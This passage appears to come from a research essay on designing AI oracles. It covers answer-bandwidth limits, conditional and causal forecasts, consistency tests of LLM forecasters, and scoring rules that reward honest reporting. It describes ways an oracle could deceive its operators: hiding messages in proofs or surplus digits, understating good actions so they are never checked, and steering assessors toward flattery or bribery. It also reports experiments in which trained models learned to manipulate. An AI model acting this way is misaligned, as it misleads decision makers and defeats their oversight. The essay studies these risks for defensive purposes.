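A contest entry about scientific experiments avoids most of this bias. The oracle ranks a million proposed experiments, and a program picks three at random and names them without revealing their ranks. The program keeps the oracle's order for those three and the names of the oracle's top ten, and deletes the rest of the ranking. People then carry out the three experiments, and independent experts rank them by how much practical knowledge they produced. The oracle earns a reward only if its order for the three matches the experts' order. Once the experts have finished, the program reveals what it kept, listing the top ten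 in random order. However, this design lets the oracle convey much more information than naming a single experiment would, since a set of ten out of a million carries about 177 bits, compared with about 20 for one name.

Neither arrangement can reward what the judges don't notice. An entrant who wanted an oracle to point out the most important paragraph in a set of AI safety proposals admitted that the oracle would learn to produce apparent rather than real insight. Armstrong replied that this would remain a problem until someone could measure real insight.

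### What each format can carry

The same arithmetic gives a rough comparison of answer formats:

| Format | What the reader learns | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Whether one statement is true | 1 |
| A probability in whole per cent | How likely one event is | 6.7 |
| One name out of 1,000 | Which option is best, but not by how much | 10 |
| A ranking of ten options | Their order, but not the gaps between them | 21.8 |
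| 1,000 letters and spaces | Reasons, and options that nobody listed | 4,755 |

These figures are the number of messages a format allows, and they don't measure how much harm each message could do. For example, a single "yes" can lead to a war if a government has decided to act on the answer.

An oracle's answer can carry more information than the reader needs. If an oracle quotes a share price to eight decimal places, the last six digits are useless to an investor but could carry about 20 bits of other information, and changing them would barely affect the oracle's score. Rounding to two decimal places removes that channel and loses almost nothing useful. Similarly, someone who will fund only one project should ask for one name rather than a ranking.

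When an oracle proves a theorem, people may not need to see the proof. A proof can hide a message in unnecessary steps, and a participant in *Contest* said he could easily write one that did. In *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, the oracle sends its proof to a program that checks it, reports one bit (whether the proof is valid) and discards the proof. A "yes" is reliable even if the oracle is hostile, because a false proof would fail the check. People learn much less from a "no", because the statement may be unprovable or too hard for the oracle, or the oracle may have chosen not to prove it. The method works for any yes-or-no question where a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". But deleting the proof prevents mathematicians from learning why the theorem is true, which they often want to know.

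### The price of a short list

A list written by people contains only answers they have already thought of. If doctors list eight possible causes of an illness and the real cause isn't among them, the oracle will pick whichever of the eight earns the most reward. A "none of these" option would let it report that the list is incomplete, but not what is missing, and the doctors would have to decide how to score that answer. They also can't discuss the question with the oracle to find out where their assumptions went wrong.

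Limiting the answers is less restrictive when people can generate the list mechanically. One contest entry asks for the most serious bug in a program, and the permitted answers are all the combinations of a place in the code and a type of bug. A program with 100,000 lines and ten types of bug gives a million possible answers, including bugs that no programmer suspects. Experts then search the chosen place, and the oracle's reward depends on how serious a bug they find. In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, one of the two joint winners for low-bandwidth questions uses the oracle similarly. People list possible lines of criticism of a plan, the oracle picks the one most worth thinking about, and people then think it through themselves.

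Nobody can review a million answers one by one, so the operators have to judge them as a class. This is easy for lines of code, because an expert can safely read any line. It is much harder for an entry in which the oracle would choose up to seven ingredients from a list of elements and compounds and set their proportions. People would try to make the new material and auction the rights, and the oracle's reward would rise with the price. Someone replied that, to maximize its reward, the oracle should invent something obviously very dangerous, because governments would bid against each other to keep it from their rivals.

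## What a conditional question asks

Operators can limit an oracle to a short list of answers. They can also leave the answers open and specify in the question how readers will respond. For example, if they expect a forecast of Covid-19 cases to change government policy, they can ask for two forecasts, one assuming the government orders social distancing and one assuming it doesn't.

A conditional forecast is a set of predictions, one for each possible action or circumstance. Boeken and colleagues give the example of the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate change, which projects average global temperatures for several levels of air pollution. The projections can be right even if nobody can predict which level will occur.

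### Three questions in similar words

*CRAwDAD* (2025) distinguishes three possible meanings of the question "Does coffee go with better exam results?" The first is whether students who drink coffee tend to score higher. The second is whether scores would improve if a teacher made students drink coffee before the exam. The third is whether Bob, who drank coffee and got 85%, would have scored lower without it. Researchers call these seeing, doing and imagining. They write P(Y | X) for the probability of Y once we learn that X happened, and P(Y | do(X)) for the probability of Y if someone sets X from outside.

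Seeing and doing give different answers when a hidden cause affects both the action and the outcome. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill, and its doctors give a drug mostly to the severe cases:

| Patients | With the drug | Recovered | Without the drug | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| Severe | 400 | 240 (60%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
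| All | 500 | 330 (66%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

The drug helps both groups, yet patients who get it recover less often overall than patients who don't, because most of them were already severely ill. This pattern is called Simpson's paradox. *Causal Probabilistic Programming via Magmadic Do-Notation* (2026) cites a real case in which open surgery seemed slightly less successful than a closed procedure. Two statisticians explained the case in 1994.

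To work out what would happen if every patient got the drug, we take the recovery rate for each level of severity and weight it by how common that level is among all patients:

P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%

P(recovery | do(no drug)) = 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%

This calculation, the back-door adjustment, is valid only if nothing besides severity affects both who gets the drug and who recovers, and the table can't show whether that is true. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) states the general result that, without causal assumptions, even perfect knowledge of how often things occur together doesn't determine what an intervention would do. Correct causal assumptions aren't enough either if a model has the frequencies wrong.

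A manager who wants to know how many patients now on the drug will recover needs the 66% figure, while a doctor deciding whether to prescribe it needs the 75% and 60% figures. If the doctors mistook 66% and 72% for the drug's effects, they would stop prescribing it, and recoveries across the hospital would fall from 69% to 60%.

Now suppose a severely ill patient went without the drug and didn't recover, and we ask whether the drug would have saved her. Out of 100 patients like her, 40 recover without the drug and 60 recover with it. If the drug never harms anyone, it would save 20 of the 60 who don't recover without it, so the chance that it would have saved her is one in three. But the drug might instead save all 60 and harm the other 40, and then it would certainly have saved her. Even a perfect trial would produce the same figures in both cases. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) notes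 that questions of this kind need stronger assumptions, about individual cases as well as averages.

Careful wording may not get the intended answer from an oracle, because the answer also depends on how the operators score the oracle. If they use a proper scoring rule on patients whom doctors treated in the usual way, 66% scores best on average, even if the question says "if we gave her the drug". To make 75% the best answer, they could score the oracle on patients who got the drug by a coin toss.

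### Putting the response into the question

A forecast usually affects events through what people do after reading it. Hudson points out that if the forecast is conditional on that response, it no longer affects its own accuracy. In the earlier dam example, no single figure could be correct, but the pair "30% without reinforcement, 1% with it" is correct whatever the owners do.

Boeken and colleagues show the same thing for their Covid-19 example, where no single forecast can be right. Suppose the officials instead ask for one forecast with distancing and one without, then choose the option with the lower risk. The oracle answers that a surge is certain without distancing and impossible with it. The officials order distancing and no surge follows, as the oracle predicted. If they had ignored the oracle and done nothing, its other forecast would have come true.

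The general condition is

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A),

where F is the forecast, A is the response and Y is the outcome. It means that once we know the response, the forecast makes no further difference to the outcome. Boeken and colleagues call such a target forecast-invariant, and P(Y | A) is then the only correct forecast.

They also prove a converse for a designer who knows only the causal diagram, meaning which variables can affect which. A correct conditional forecast is then guaranteed to exist only if the diagram shows that the condition screens the forecast off from the outcome. Otherwise, at least one possible world that fits the diagram has no correct forecast. A particular case may still have one, as the crowdfunding campaign did at 2/3.

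Forecast-invariance also removes the choice among self-consistent answers. The founder whose startup had three such answers could ask for her chance of success if investors put in a million dollars, and again if they put in nothing. If the forecast affects her company only through investment, each question has one correct answer. Neither answer predicts how much investors will put in. That matters little to someone who controls the condition, such as the dam's owners, but a supplier deciding whether to give the founder credit still has to guess the amount.

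The oracle still influences which action people take. The officials ordered distancing because of its answer, and they would never have discovered a false forecast for the option they rejected. Whether a scoring rule can reward such a forecast is a separate problem.

### Where the condition leaks

The guarantee fails if the forecast affects the outcome by a route that the condition leaves out. Suppose households as well as officials read the Covid-19 forecast. If the oracle announces a probability q of a surge without a distancing order, enough people stay at home anyway to make the real probability 1 − q/2. An announcement of 100% would be wrong, because the real probability would be 50%, and the self-consistent answer is 2/3. The operators could add household behaviour to the condition, but ten yes-or-no circumstances already make 1,024 combinations, each needing its own forecast. Boeken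 and colleagues mention another remedy from the pandemic, forecasting only a short time ahead, before new policies could have much effect.

Confounding causes a less obvious leak. At the hospital, the recovery rate among patients who get the drug depends on which patients get it, and the oracle's answer can change who does. Suppose the oracle publishes the figures from the records, 66% with the drug and 72% without. The doctors conclude that the drug is harmful and keep it as a last resort for severe cases. The recovery rates are then 60% with the drug and 80% without, so both published figures are wrong.

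If the oracle publishes 60% and 80% instead, the doctors behave the same way and the forecast is correct. If it publishes 75% and 60%, they give everyone the drug, and 75% recover. Both pairs therefore match what people observe after publication, but five fewer patients in every hundred recover under the first pair. Boeken and colleagues avoid this problem in their main results by assuming that nothing confounds the action with the outcome. The operators could also include severity in the condition, because a severely ill patient on the drug has a 60% chance of recovery regardless of who else receives it.

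Improbable conditions leave the model with little evidence. If doctors have tried a treatment on only four comparable patients and three recovered, the estimate of 75% has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. With 400 such patients, it would be about 2 points. If an action A will certainly not happen, P(Y | A) has no value under the usual definition, which divides by the probability of A, in this case zero. So Boeken and colleagues have to use the causal model to specify what a correct forecast would be.

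A condition that is merely unlikely can also lead an oracle to describe a different situation from the one the asker meant. Suppose someone asks what unemployment will be next year if the central bank raises interest rates by five percentage points tomorrow. Central banks do this mostly in a currency crisis, so an oracle that treats the condition as evidence about the economy will describe a country in crisis, while one that treats it as an intervention will describe today's economy after a sudden rise in rates. Similarly, a text generator given an improbable opening can continue it to fit the unusual circumstances in which such an opening would be likely, instead of the ones the user had in mind.

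People also can't check a forecast whose condition never occurs. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *CruxBench*, which tested whether language models could propose informative questions about future events. To measure how informative one question was, they needed the probability of the larger event after a "yes" and after a "no", but only one of those answers occurred. They could estimate the average over 293 larger questions, but not how informative any single question was.

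### Whether the answers fit together

Researchers can check whether some conditional forecasts are consistent without waiting for outcomes. If a model gives rain a probability of 50%, and a flood a probability of 60% if it rains, it should give "rain and a flood" the product of the two, 30%.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, put related questions of this kind to several models separately and calculated how much money someone could be sure of making by betting against the answers. An answer set failed if the inconsistency was at least as bad as giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the stronger reasoning models at the time, failed often:

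| What should hold | Failures on prediction-platform questions | Failures on news questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |
| The same rule with three events | 30% | 54% |
| P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 47% | 45% |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 52% |

Forecasters that followed the first rule more closely also made more accurate forecasts. The correlation between their inconsistency and their Brier error was 0.92 on the platform questions and 0.71 on the news questions. Some of this correlation arises because more capable models do better at both. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to satisfy one rule, its accuracy and its consistency with the other rules did not reliably improve.

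Newer models do much better. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven of them short sets of records, such as the past reports of a news source. In separate conversations, he asked how likely a claim was, how likely the source was to be careful, and how likely the claim was if the source was careful and if it was careless. He then compared the direct answer about the claim with the probability implied by the other answers. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM 5.3 and Claude Haiku 5.5, it was equivalent to 6 to 10 points near an even chance.

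Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to distinguish unstable answers from beliefs that contradict each other. GLM's inconsistency came mostly from unstable answers, which averaging several answers would reduce. Gemini's tended to persist across all three wordings. In all seven models, larger gaps went with larger errors, so an operator could use the gap as a warning even when nobody can check the answer.

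These tests involved short records with a known answer, whereas Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used forecasts of real share returns. They asked 15 models for the probabilities of single events and of combinations of events. Dividing the probability of a combination by that of a single event in it gives a conditional probability. A bettor could exploit inconsistencies in the forecasts to guarantee a profit, which ranged from 0.2% of the total stake against GPT-OSS-120B to 20% against Mistral Small 3.2. In further tests on GPT-OSS-120B, adding questions that linked two shares made the forecasts less consistent, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the inconsistency tenfold.

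Consistency doesn't show that a model has answered the right question. At the hospital, half the patients get the drug and 69% of all patients recover. The figures 66% and 72% average to 69%, so they pass the third check in the table. The doctor's figures, 75% and 60%, average to 67.5% and fail it, even though they correctly describe the drug's effect. A researcher who applies this check has to know that "if" in the model's answers means "if we learn that". Otherwise the check penalises a model for giving the answer a decision-maker needs.

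### Whether models distinguish seeing from doing

Potash included a few questions about interventions, and nearly all the models' answers agreed with the back-door adjustment. But only five of the questions he gave every model were about interventions, and each came with a complete table of counts, so they tested whether a model can calculate the adjustment when it has all the numbers.

The most widely used test of causal reasoning is CLadder, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about all three levels. Recent models often score above 90% on it, but *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) found that these scores are weak evidence of causal reasoning. The questions have no definite answer without their background conditions and causal diagram, yet removing both lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When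 the researchers removed probabilities needed for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly, but almost always got it wrong after "hard" was deleted from "hard-working".

Many CLadder questions about interventions give the outcome's probability with and without the action, and comparing the two nearly always produces the expected answer. Someone who used this shortcut at the hospital would compare 66% with 72% and conclude that the drug does harm. Clarke and colleagues think that models have probably learned such patterns from published copies of the data. They also report that frontier models scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on CounterBench, a similar test where guessing would score about 50%. But CounterBench covers only counterfactual questions, so that result is weaker evidence about interventions.

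*Caliper* (2026) found another sign that models rely on familiar words. Changing the variable names in CLadder lowered accuracy on questions about interventions by an average of 7.6 points, but barely affected accuracy on questions about seeing. The five models were small and had scored only 58% to 65% on the intervention questions before the change.

Forecasts of real experiments are more encouraging. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised, and asked how large the effects would be. The results came out after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra had a mean squared error of 0.021, with effects measured in standard deviations of the outcome. The older GPT-5.1 had an error of 0.030. Always predicting no effect gave 0.040,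 and predicting the average effect in the other papers gave 0.035.

These are real questions about interventions, and the answers were probably not in the training data. But the plans described the experiments in detail, so the models didn't have to notice that a correlation might be misleading. The plans also covered only interventions that researchers thought worth trying and were able to carry out, whereas people may want an oracle's advice about actions that nobody has tested.

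A model can also describe people well and still misjudge how they would respond to an intervention. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) examined simulated survey answers for 11 interventions in 62 countries. Choosing prompts that made the answers more like those of real, untreated people could make the estimated effects less accurate. An oracle's record on questions about what we would observe is therefore a poor guide to how reliably it predicts what would happen if we intervened.

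How people ask also affects whether a model warns them about confounding. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models scenarios about companies adopting AI, with correlations too weak to establish a cause. The models held back from a causal conclusion in 92% to 100% of trials when asked for an academic assessment, but in only 7% to 18% when asked for practical advice on the same evidence. A follow-up sentence asking the model to reconsider its judgement in terms of causal relationships restored the caution in at least 71% of cases for every model.

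Okumura's working paper uses only six scenarios. In them, the models could often recognise the problem but seldom mentioned it to someone who wanted a recommendation. To guard against this, an operator can ask for the causal assessment separately, before asking what to do.

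## Scoring forecasts that decide which action is taken

People who ask an oracle to forecast the outcome of each possible action usually plan to take the action with the best forecast, and they can then check only that forecast. An oracle can exploit this by lying about an action so that people don't take it, because nothing that happens later can then lower its score for that forecast.

Suppose a charity can pay for one well and has two possible sites. Site A has a 50% chance of water and site B has a 25% chance. The charity asks an oracle for both probabilities and drills where the forecast is higher. This is the max rule, the simplest decision rule. The oracle's reward is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The logarithmic score is strictly proper, like the Brier score.

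| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Site drilled | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | A | 0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.693 |
| 20% | 25% | B | 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562 |

The oracle scores higher by understating the chance of water at site A. The charity's chance of finding water falls by half, and it will never learn why from its records, since wells at sites like B strike water a quarter of the time, as the oracle forecast. The probabilities come from *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, a 2010 paper by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. Hudson retells the paper's example with unnamed actions instead of wells. Boeken and colleagues work through the same case with the Brier score and find that lying raises the expected score from −0.25 to about −0.19.

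The oracle can understate a good action's prospects without lowering its score, but overstating a bad action's prospects does lower it. To get site B drilled while telling the truth about A, the oracle would have to give B a probability above 50%, and that forecast would be scored. Its expected score would then be slightly below −0.693, which is no better than it would get by being honest.

If a third site had a 1% chance of water, an honest forecast for it would have an expected score of −0.056, far better than for A or B. The oracle would maximize its expected score by reporting 0% for A and B, so that the charity drilled at the third site, which is almost certainly dry.

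### Why no neutral scoring rule works

Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule, which is the usual kind, is "quasi-strictly proper" when a single forecaster advises a decision maker who follows the max rule. A symmetric rule gives the same score when the outcomes' labels are swapped. Under a quasi-strictly proper rule, the forecaster gets its best score only if the decision maker takes the action she would choose if she knew the truth, and only if the forecast for that action is honest. Lying about the other actions also never raises the score.

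Suppose there are two possible outcomes and the rule scores only the forecast for the chosen action. Under any strictly proper rule, the graph of an honest forecaster's expected score against the event's probability curves upwards. If the rule also treats the two outcomes symmetrically, the expected score is the same at 25% as at 75%, so the graph is lowest at 50%. Site A's probability is 50%, so the oracle can raise its expected score by getting the charity to drill anywhere else.

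The theorem would not apply if the operators gave a higher reward for water than for a dry hole, but they would then have to decide how much to value each outcome. Hudson values symmetry because it avoids the need to specify what people want, which is a famously difficult part of AI alignment.

Boeken and colleagues prove a more general impossibility theorem, which allows for any decision rule. It shows that even when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action taken, ordinary scoring rules can reward a false forecast about that action. Suppose the charity distrusts any forecast above 85% and drills at site A if it gets one. Another site, D, has a 90% chance of water. If the oracle reports 90%, the charity drills at A and the expected Brier score is −0.25. If it reports 85%, the charity drills at D and the expected score is −(0.90 − 0.85)² − 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.0925. The false forecast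 helps the charity here, but the oracle would give it even if the charity had good reason to avoid D.

The proof uses the same kind of decision rule, one that leads to the more predictable action only after a particular false forecast about that action. A version of the argument covers decision makers who give every action some chance of being chosen, so choosing at random isn't enough unless the scoring changes too. How much the theorem matters in practice depends on who sets the decision rule. A charity that reliably follows the max rule avoids the problem at site D but not the one at site A.

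### Choosing at random

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, studied decision markets, in which experts take turns revising a set of conditional forecasts and are paid according to how much they improve on the previous forecasts. In their example, a project manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish on time. The market currently gives developer A 60% and developer B 80%. An expert who believes the true figures are 70% and 80% can earn money only by correcting the forecast for A. Her best strategy is to push the forecast for B below 70%, so that the manager hires A. Her motive differs from that of the oracle at the wells, since she wants the manager to choose the developer whose forecast she can improve, but she too lies about an option that nobody will test.

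Their remedy has two parts. The decision maker chooses at random, with every action possible, and divides the score by the probability of the action she took. If action a has probability d(a) and the forecast for it has an expected score of s(a), the forecaster expects

Σ d(a) × s(a)/d(a) = Σ s(a).

Each score is divided by the probability of the action taken, so the probabilities cancel in the expected score. Each action therefore counts once, and the forecaster can't gain by changing which one is likely. Suppose the charity drills at the better-looking site 99% of the time and at the other 1% of the time. The score for a result from the unlikely site is then multiplied by 100. An oracle that honestly reports 50% for site A and 25% for site B has an expected log score of −0.693 − 0.562 = −1.255. If it reports 20% for site A instead, the charity usually drills at B, but the oracle's expected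 score falls to −0.916 − 0.562 = −1.479.

Chen and colleagues also prove that a strict incentive to be honest about every action requires every action to have some chance of being chosen. If two beliefs differ only about an action with no chance of being chosen, any given report earns the same on average under both. No payment rule can then make the honest report uniquely best under each belief.

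The method becomes expensive as the choice becomes less random, because the payment for an action is divided by the probability of taking it. The maximum payment grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero, so a budget sets a minimum probability for each action. If the payment before division could reach $100 and the budget is $10,000, the action needs at least a 1% chance. With 20 such actions, the best one can have at most an 81% chance, because the other 19 need at least 19% between them.

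The decision maker must also take whichever action the random draw selects. Chen and colleagues say that a manager's promise to hire the slower developer if the draw demands it is not credible, because managers prefer faster developers. For some questions, keeping the promise would be indefensible. Nobody should release an untested virus because a random number came up. But if the operators would refuse, the real probability of the action is zero, and the oracle can give any forecast for it without affecting its score. Hudson adds that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data. An action with a one-in-a-million chance would come up about once in a million training episodes.

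### Paying the oracle for results

The operators can instead give up neutrality and reward good outcomes. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) consider an expert who recommends an action and forecasts its outcome. The decision maker takes that action, then pays the expert according to the forecast and the actual outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask which payment rules lead the expert to be honest in both the recommendation and the forecast.

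The simplest rule rewards the oracle in proportion to how much the decision maker values the outcome. If the reward is 1 for water and 0 for a dry hole, an oracle that puts the chance of water at 50% for site A and 25% for site B has a higher expected reward if the charity drills at A. But reporting 90% for A would give it the same expected reward as reporting 50%, because the charity drills at A either way. The charity therefore learns which site is better but can't rely on the reported probabilities.

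Boeken and colleagues show how to get both if the operators know that the expected values of any two actions differ by more than Δ. They add an ordinary proper score, scaled to lie between 0 and Δ, for the forecast of the chosen action. In the wells example, the difference is 0.25, so Δ could be 0.2. With a score of 1 minus the squared error, an honest oracle's expected total is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65. Steering the charity to B would give it an expected total of at most 0.4125, because the bonus for accuracy is too small to make up for the lost water. But when two actions are nearly equal in value, Δ must be tiny, and so must the reward for an accurate forecast.

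The charity can wait and rate the result it gets, which weakens Hudson's objection that people often can't specify their utility function, the measure of how much they value each outcome. A more serious problem, which Hudson also notes, is that the method can fail when outcomes alter what the decision maker wants or her ability to report it honestly. An oracle that could recommend actions that lead to the assessor being flattered, bribed or frightened into giving a better rating would have a reason to do so. Rewarding the oracle for results gives it a stake in what happens, which most designers of oracles try to avoid.

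A charity could use two oracles to choose where to drill a well. One recommends a site and earns more if the well succeeds, and the other forecasts the result at the recommended site and earns an ordinary proper score. Neither can gain by giving a misleading answer, even if the two know different things. The charity still has to rate the outcome, and the oracle that recommends the site still benefits from a higher rating.

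### Scoring the error alone

The Brier score's penalty for uncertainty is what makes some actions more rewarding than others, so Boeken and colleagues propose charging the oracle only for inaccuracy. One result isn't enough to do this, since a dry hole after a forecast of 50% could mean that the forecast was wrong or that the charity was unlucky. With n results from the same action, of which a share p̂ were successes, an unbiased estimate of the squared error of a forecast f is

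(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

Suppose the charity drills two wells under identical conditions. The formula then gives these penalties:

| Result | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Both wells strike water | (1 − f)² |
| One does and one doesn't | −f(1 − f) |
| Neither does | f² |

If each well has probability p of striking water, these penalties average exactly (f − p)². An honest oracle therefore expects zero penalty at both site A and site B, so it gains nothing by preferring the more predictable one. The estimate is noisy with only two wells, but the noise doesn't change which report is best on average.

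This method also works when a forecast affects the outcome in a way the condition doesn't cover, as long as a correct forecast exists. With repeated campaigns of the same type, the crowdfunding oracle from earlier would do best by announcing its self-consistent forecast of 2/3 instead of claiming that success was certain.

The formula needs at least two results for each action, but people make many important decisions only once. Drilling two wells side by side wouldn't solve this, because they would probably both be dry or both strike water. The method also leaves the oracle indifferent between honesty and some harmful lies. If it falsely reports 20% for A and correctly reports 25% for B, the charity drills at B and the expected penalty is still zero. Any slight leaning the oracle had picked up elsewhere could therefore determine whether it steers the charity to B.

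### Two oracles in competition

Hudson keeps a symmetric scoring rule and a choice without randomness, but uses more than one oracle. Each is scored on how much better it does than the others. If the decision maker takes action a, oracle i receives

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ,ₐ, qₐ) − the average of s(pⱼ,ₐ, qₐ) over the other oracles j,

where pᵢ,ₐ is oracle i's forecast for that action, qₐ is the true distribution of outcomes, and s is any symmetric, strictly proper rule. With two oracles, each receives its own score minus its rival's. The payments always add up to zero.

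At the wells, moving from site A to site B raises an honest forecaster's score from −0.693 to −0.562. It raises both oracles' scores equally, so the difference between them remains zero. Making outcomes harder to predict wouldn't help an oracle either. Once the site is chosen, an oracle's report can't change its rival's score, so the oracle faces an ordinary proper scoring rule and does best by reporting honestly on that site.

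The charity still needs a rule for cases where the oracles disagree. Hudson's main theorem uses an "optimistic" rule, in which the charity considers only the more favourable forecast for each site and then drills at the site that looks best. Suppose the oracles are honest except where the table says otherwise:

| False reports | Site drilled | First oracle | Second oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | 0 | 0 |
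| First gives A 20% | A | −0.223 | +0.223 |
| First gives B 60% | B | −0.253 | +0.253 |
| Both give A 20% | B | 0 | 0 |

An oracle that lies alone loses, but if both oracles understate site A's chances, the lie goes unpunished and both score zero. Either could then do better by telling the truth. If the second oracle went back to reporting 50% for A, the charity would drill there and that oracle would gain 0.223. The joint lie is therefore not an equilibrium, because in an equilibrium no oracle can gain by changing only its own report.

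The general proof is similar. With two oracles, either can secure a score of zero by copying the other's report. Since the scores add up to zero, both must expect zero in any equilibrium. Suppose one oracle's report makes some action look better than the best action really is. The decision maker then takes an action with an inflated forecast. The other oracle can forecast that action honestly without changing the choice, because the decision maker judges each action by the more favourable of its two forecasts. The honest oracle then expects to score more than zero, so this can't be an equilibrium.

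Suppose instead that one oracle makes the best action look worse than it is. The other oracle can report honestly on that action. No other action looks better than the best one really is, so the decision maker takes the best action, and the honest oracle again expects a score above zero. So in every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the action she would choose if she knew the truth, and both oracles forecast its outcome honestly. Hudson's theorem extends this result to more than two oracles.

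A decision maker may find it hard to stay optimistic when one oracle warns of disaster and the other doesn't. Hudson proves that with two oracles, the decision maker can average their forecasts instead, provided her preferences satisfy the independence axiom. This axiom says that if she prefers one gamble to another, mixing the same third gamble into both doesn't reverse her preference. With three or more oracles, averaging can fail because one honest oracle may not outweigh several that make the best action look worse than it is. Picking one oracle at random and following its forecasts works for any number of oracles.

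Hudson also proves that a symmetric scoring rule can be quasi-strictly proper only if it is zero-sum, and concludes that incentives for honesty are very unlikely to arise by accident. Training several forecasters and rewarding each for its own accuracy would not create those incentives.

### Forecasts for the actions that nobody takes

Competition gives the oracles no reason to lie about the action that the charity rejects, but it discourages only large errors about it. If one oracle's forecast for site B is inaccurate enough, the other can exaggerate B's prospects just enough to get it drilled and still win the comparison.

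To do so, the rival has to give B slightly more than 50%, which earns it about −0.693 under the logarithmic score when the true chance is 25%. The rival gains from exaggerating only if the first oracle's forecast for B would score worse, as a forecast below about 8% would. Any forecast for B between about 8% and 50% can therefore persist in equilibrium. Under the Brier score, even a forecast of 0% can. Hudson notes that the best rule for limiting such errors depends on the decision maker's preferences and on what she already believes.

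False forecasts for the rejected options hardly matter to a charity that only wants to drill in the right place. They matter more if people want to learn from those options, or if developers use the forecasts to train another AI system. Hudson describes a system that proposes actions and learns from their predicted outcomes, because it can try only one of them in the real world. It would learn the wrong lessons from false forecasts for the untried actions.

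A little randomness in the charity's choice helps, and it needs less with competing oracles than Chen and colleagues require with a single forecaster. If the charity sometimes drills at B and meets a few reasonable conditions on how it randomises, both oracles must be honest about A and B. The charity can still rule out a site beside a chemical dump. In equilibrium, it chooses each site with the same probability as it would if it knew the truth. It can therefore rely on the forecasts to rule out that site correctly, though perhaps not to learn how bad the water there would be.

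Hudson also considers a decision maker who always takes an action on which the oracles disagree, if there is one. This makes honesty about every action the only equilibrium, but the rule depends on honest oracles agreeing perfectly. If their honest forecasts differ even slightly on every action, her choice has nothing to do with the actions' merits.

All these guarantees apply only to the actions as the question describes them. In Hudson's example, a professor asks about nearby restaurants without saying what she would order. An oracle could push her towards a cheap dish by predicting that she won't enjoy her meal. She can make each dish a separate option, but the list may become enormous. Hudson proves that she can search it by repeatedly halving it, asking at each step for forecasts of the outcome if she continues with one half or the other. A thousand options take about ten comparisons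 and a million take about twenty. She could also ask an oracle that isn't in the competition to predict her final choice, and then compare that option with "anything else".

### Experiments with a small model

Hudson tested the idea in an artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences was more likely to take the actions whose forecasts it preferred. Hudson trained models to forecast the outcomes and let the training process account for how each forecast would change the decision maker's choice. Developers would not normally train a model this way, but doing so reliably creates an incentive to manipulate.

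Models trained on their own scores became the most accurate about whichever action the decision maker took. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and from that point her results stopped improving. The problem reinforced itself, because the worse a model's forecast for an action became, the more the model gained by keeping her from taking that action. With models trained on the zero-sum score, both kinds of accuracy and her results kept improving.

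In another experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate and tried to remove the behavior with further training. He tested two versions of the zero-sum score. One compared a model with an exact copy of itself, and the other used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from the same model. He also tested ordinary training in which the model could no longer learn from its effect on the choice. The dropout version reduced manipulation fastest and by the largest amount. Hudson guesses that it led the decision maker to try a wider range of actions.

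The exact copy did no better than ordinary training, and the formula shows why. The training objective is

Σ D(a) × [s(pₐ, qₐ) − s(p̄ₐ, qₐ)],

where D(a) is the probability of action a and p̄ is the copy's forecast, which training treats as fixed. A change in the forecast can alter D(a), but the bracket it multiplies is zero because the two forecasts are identical. Only the direct effect on s(pₐ, qₐ) remains, and that is what ordinary training on fixed choices would have adjusted anyway.

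The results held when Hudson used the Brier score, averaged the forecasts, added more predictors, trained the models on historical data first, or excluded actions that looked worse than the median. They still provide little evidence about a system that searches for the report with the highest score, which is the case the theorem covers. In the main experiments, every action also had some chance of being taken, so the models learned from actions that a decision maker following the max rule would never have tried. Hudson suggests testing richer environments next, especially ones with real data. Boeken and colleagues (2025) list the competition as one way around their theorem and develop the utility-based and error-based scores as others.

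### Unequal knowledge and shared interests

The theorems assume that every oracle knows the true probabilities. Suppose one of the charity's two oracles knows nothing and forecasts 50% for every site. Its logarithmic score is −0.693 whatever happens, so the better-informed oracle receives its own score plus 0.693 and again has an incentive to misreport. If the charity averages the forecasts, the informed oracle can report 20% for A and 25% for B. The averages are then 35% and 37.5%, so the charity drills at B and the informed oracle gains 0.131, compared with zero if it had reported honestly.

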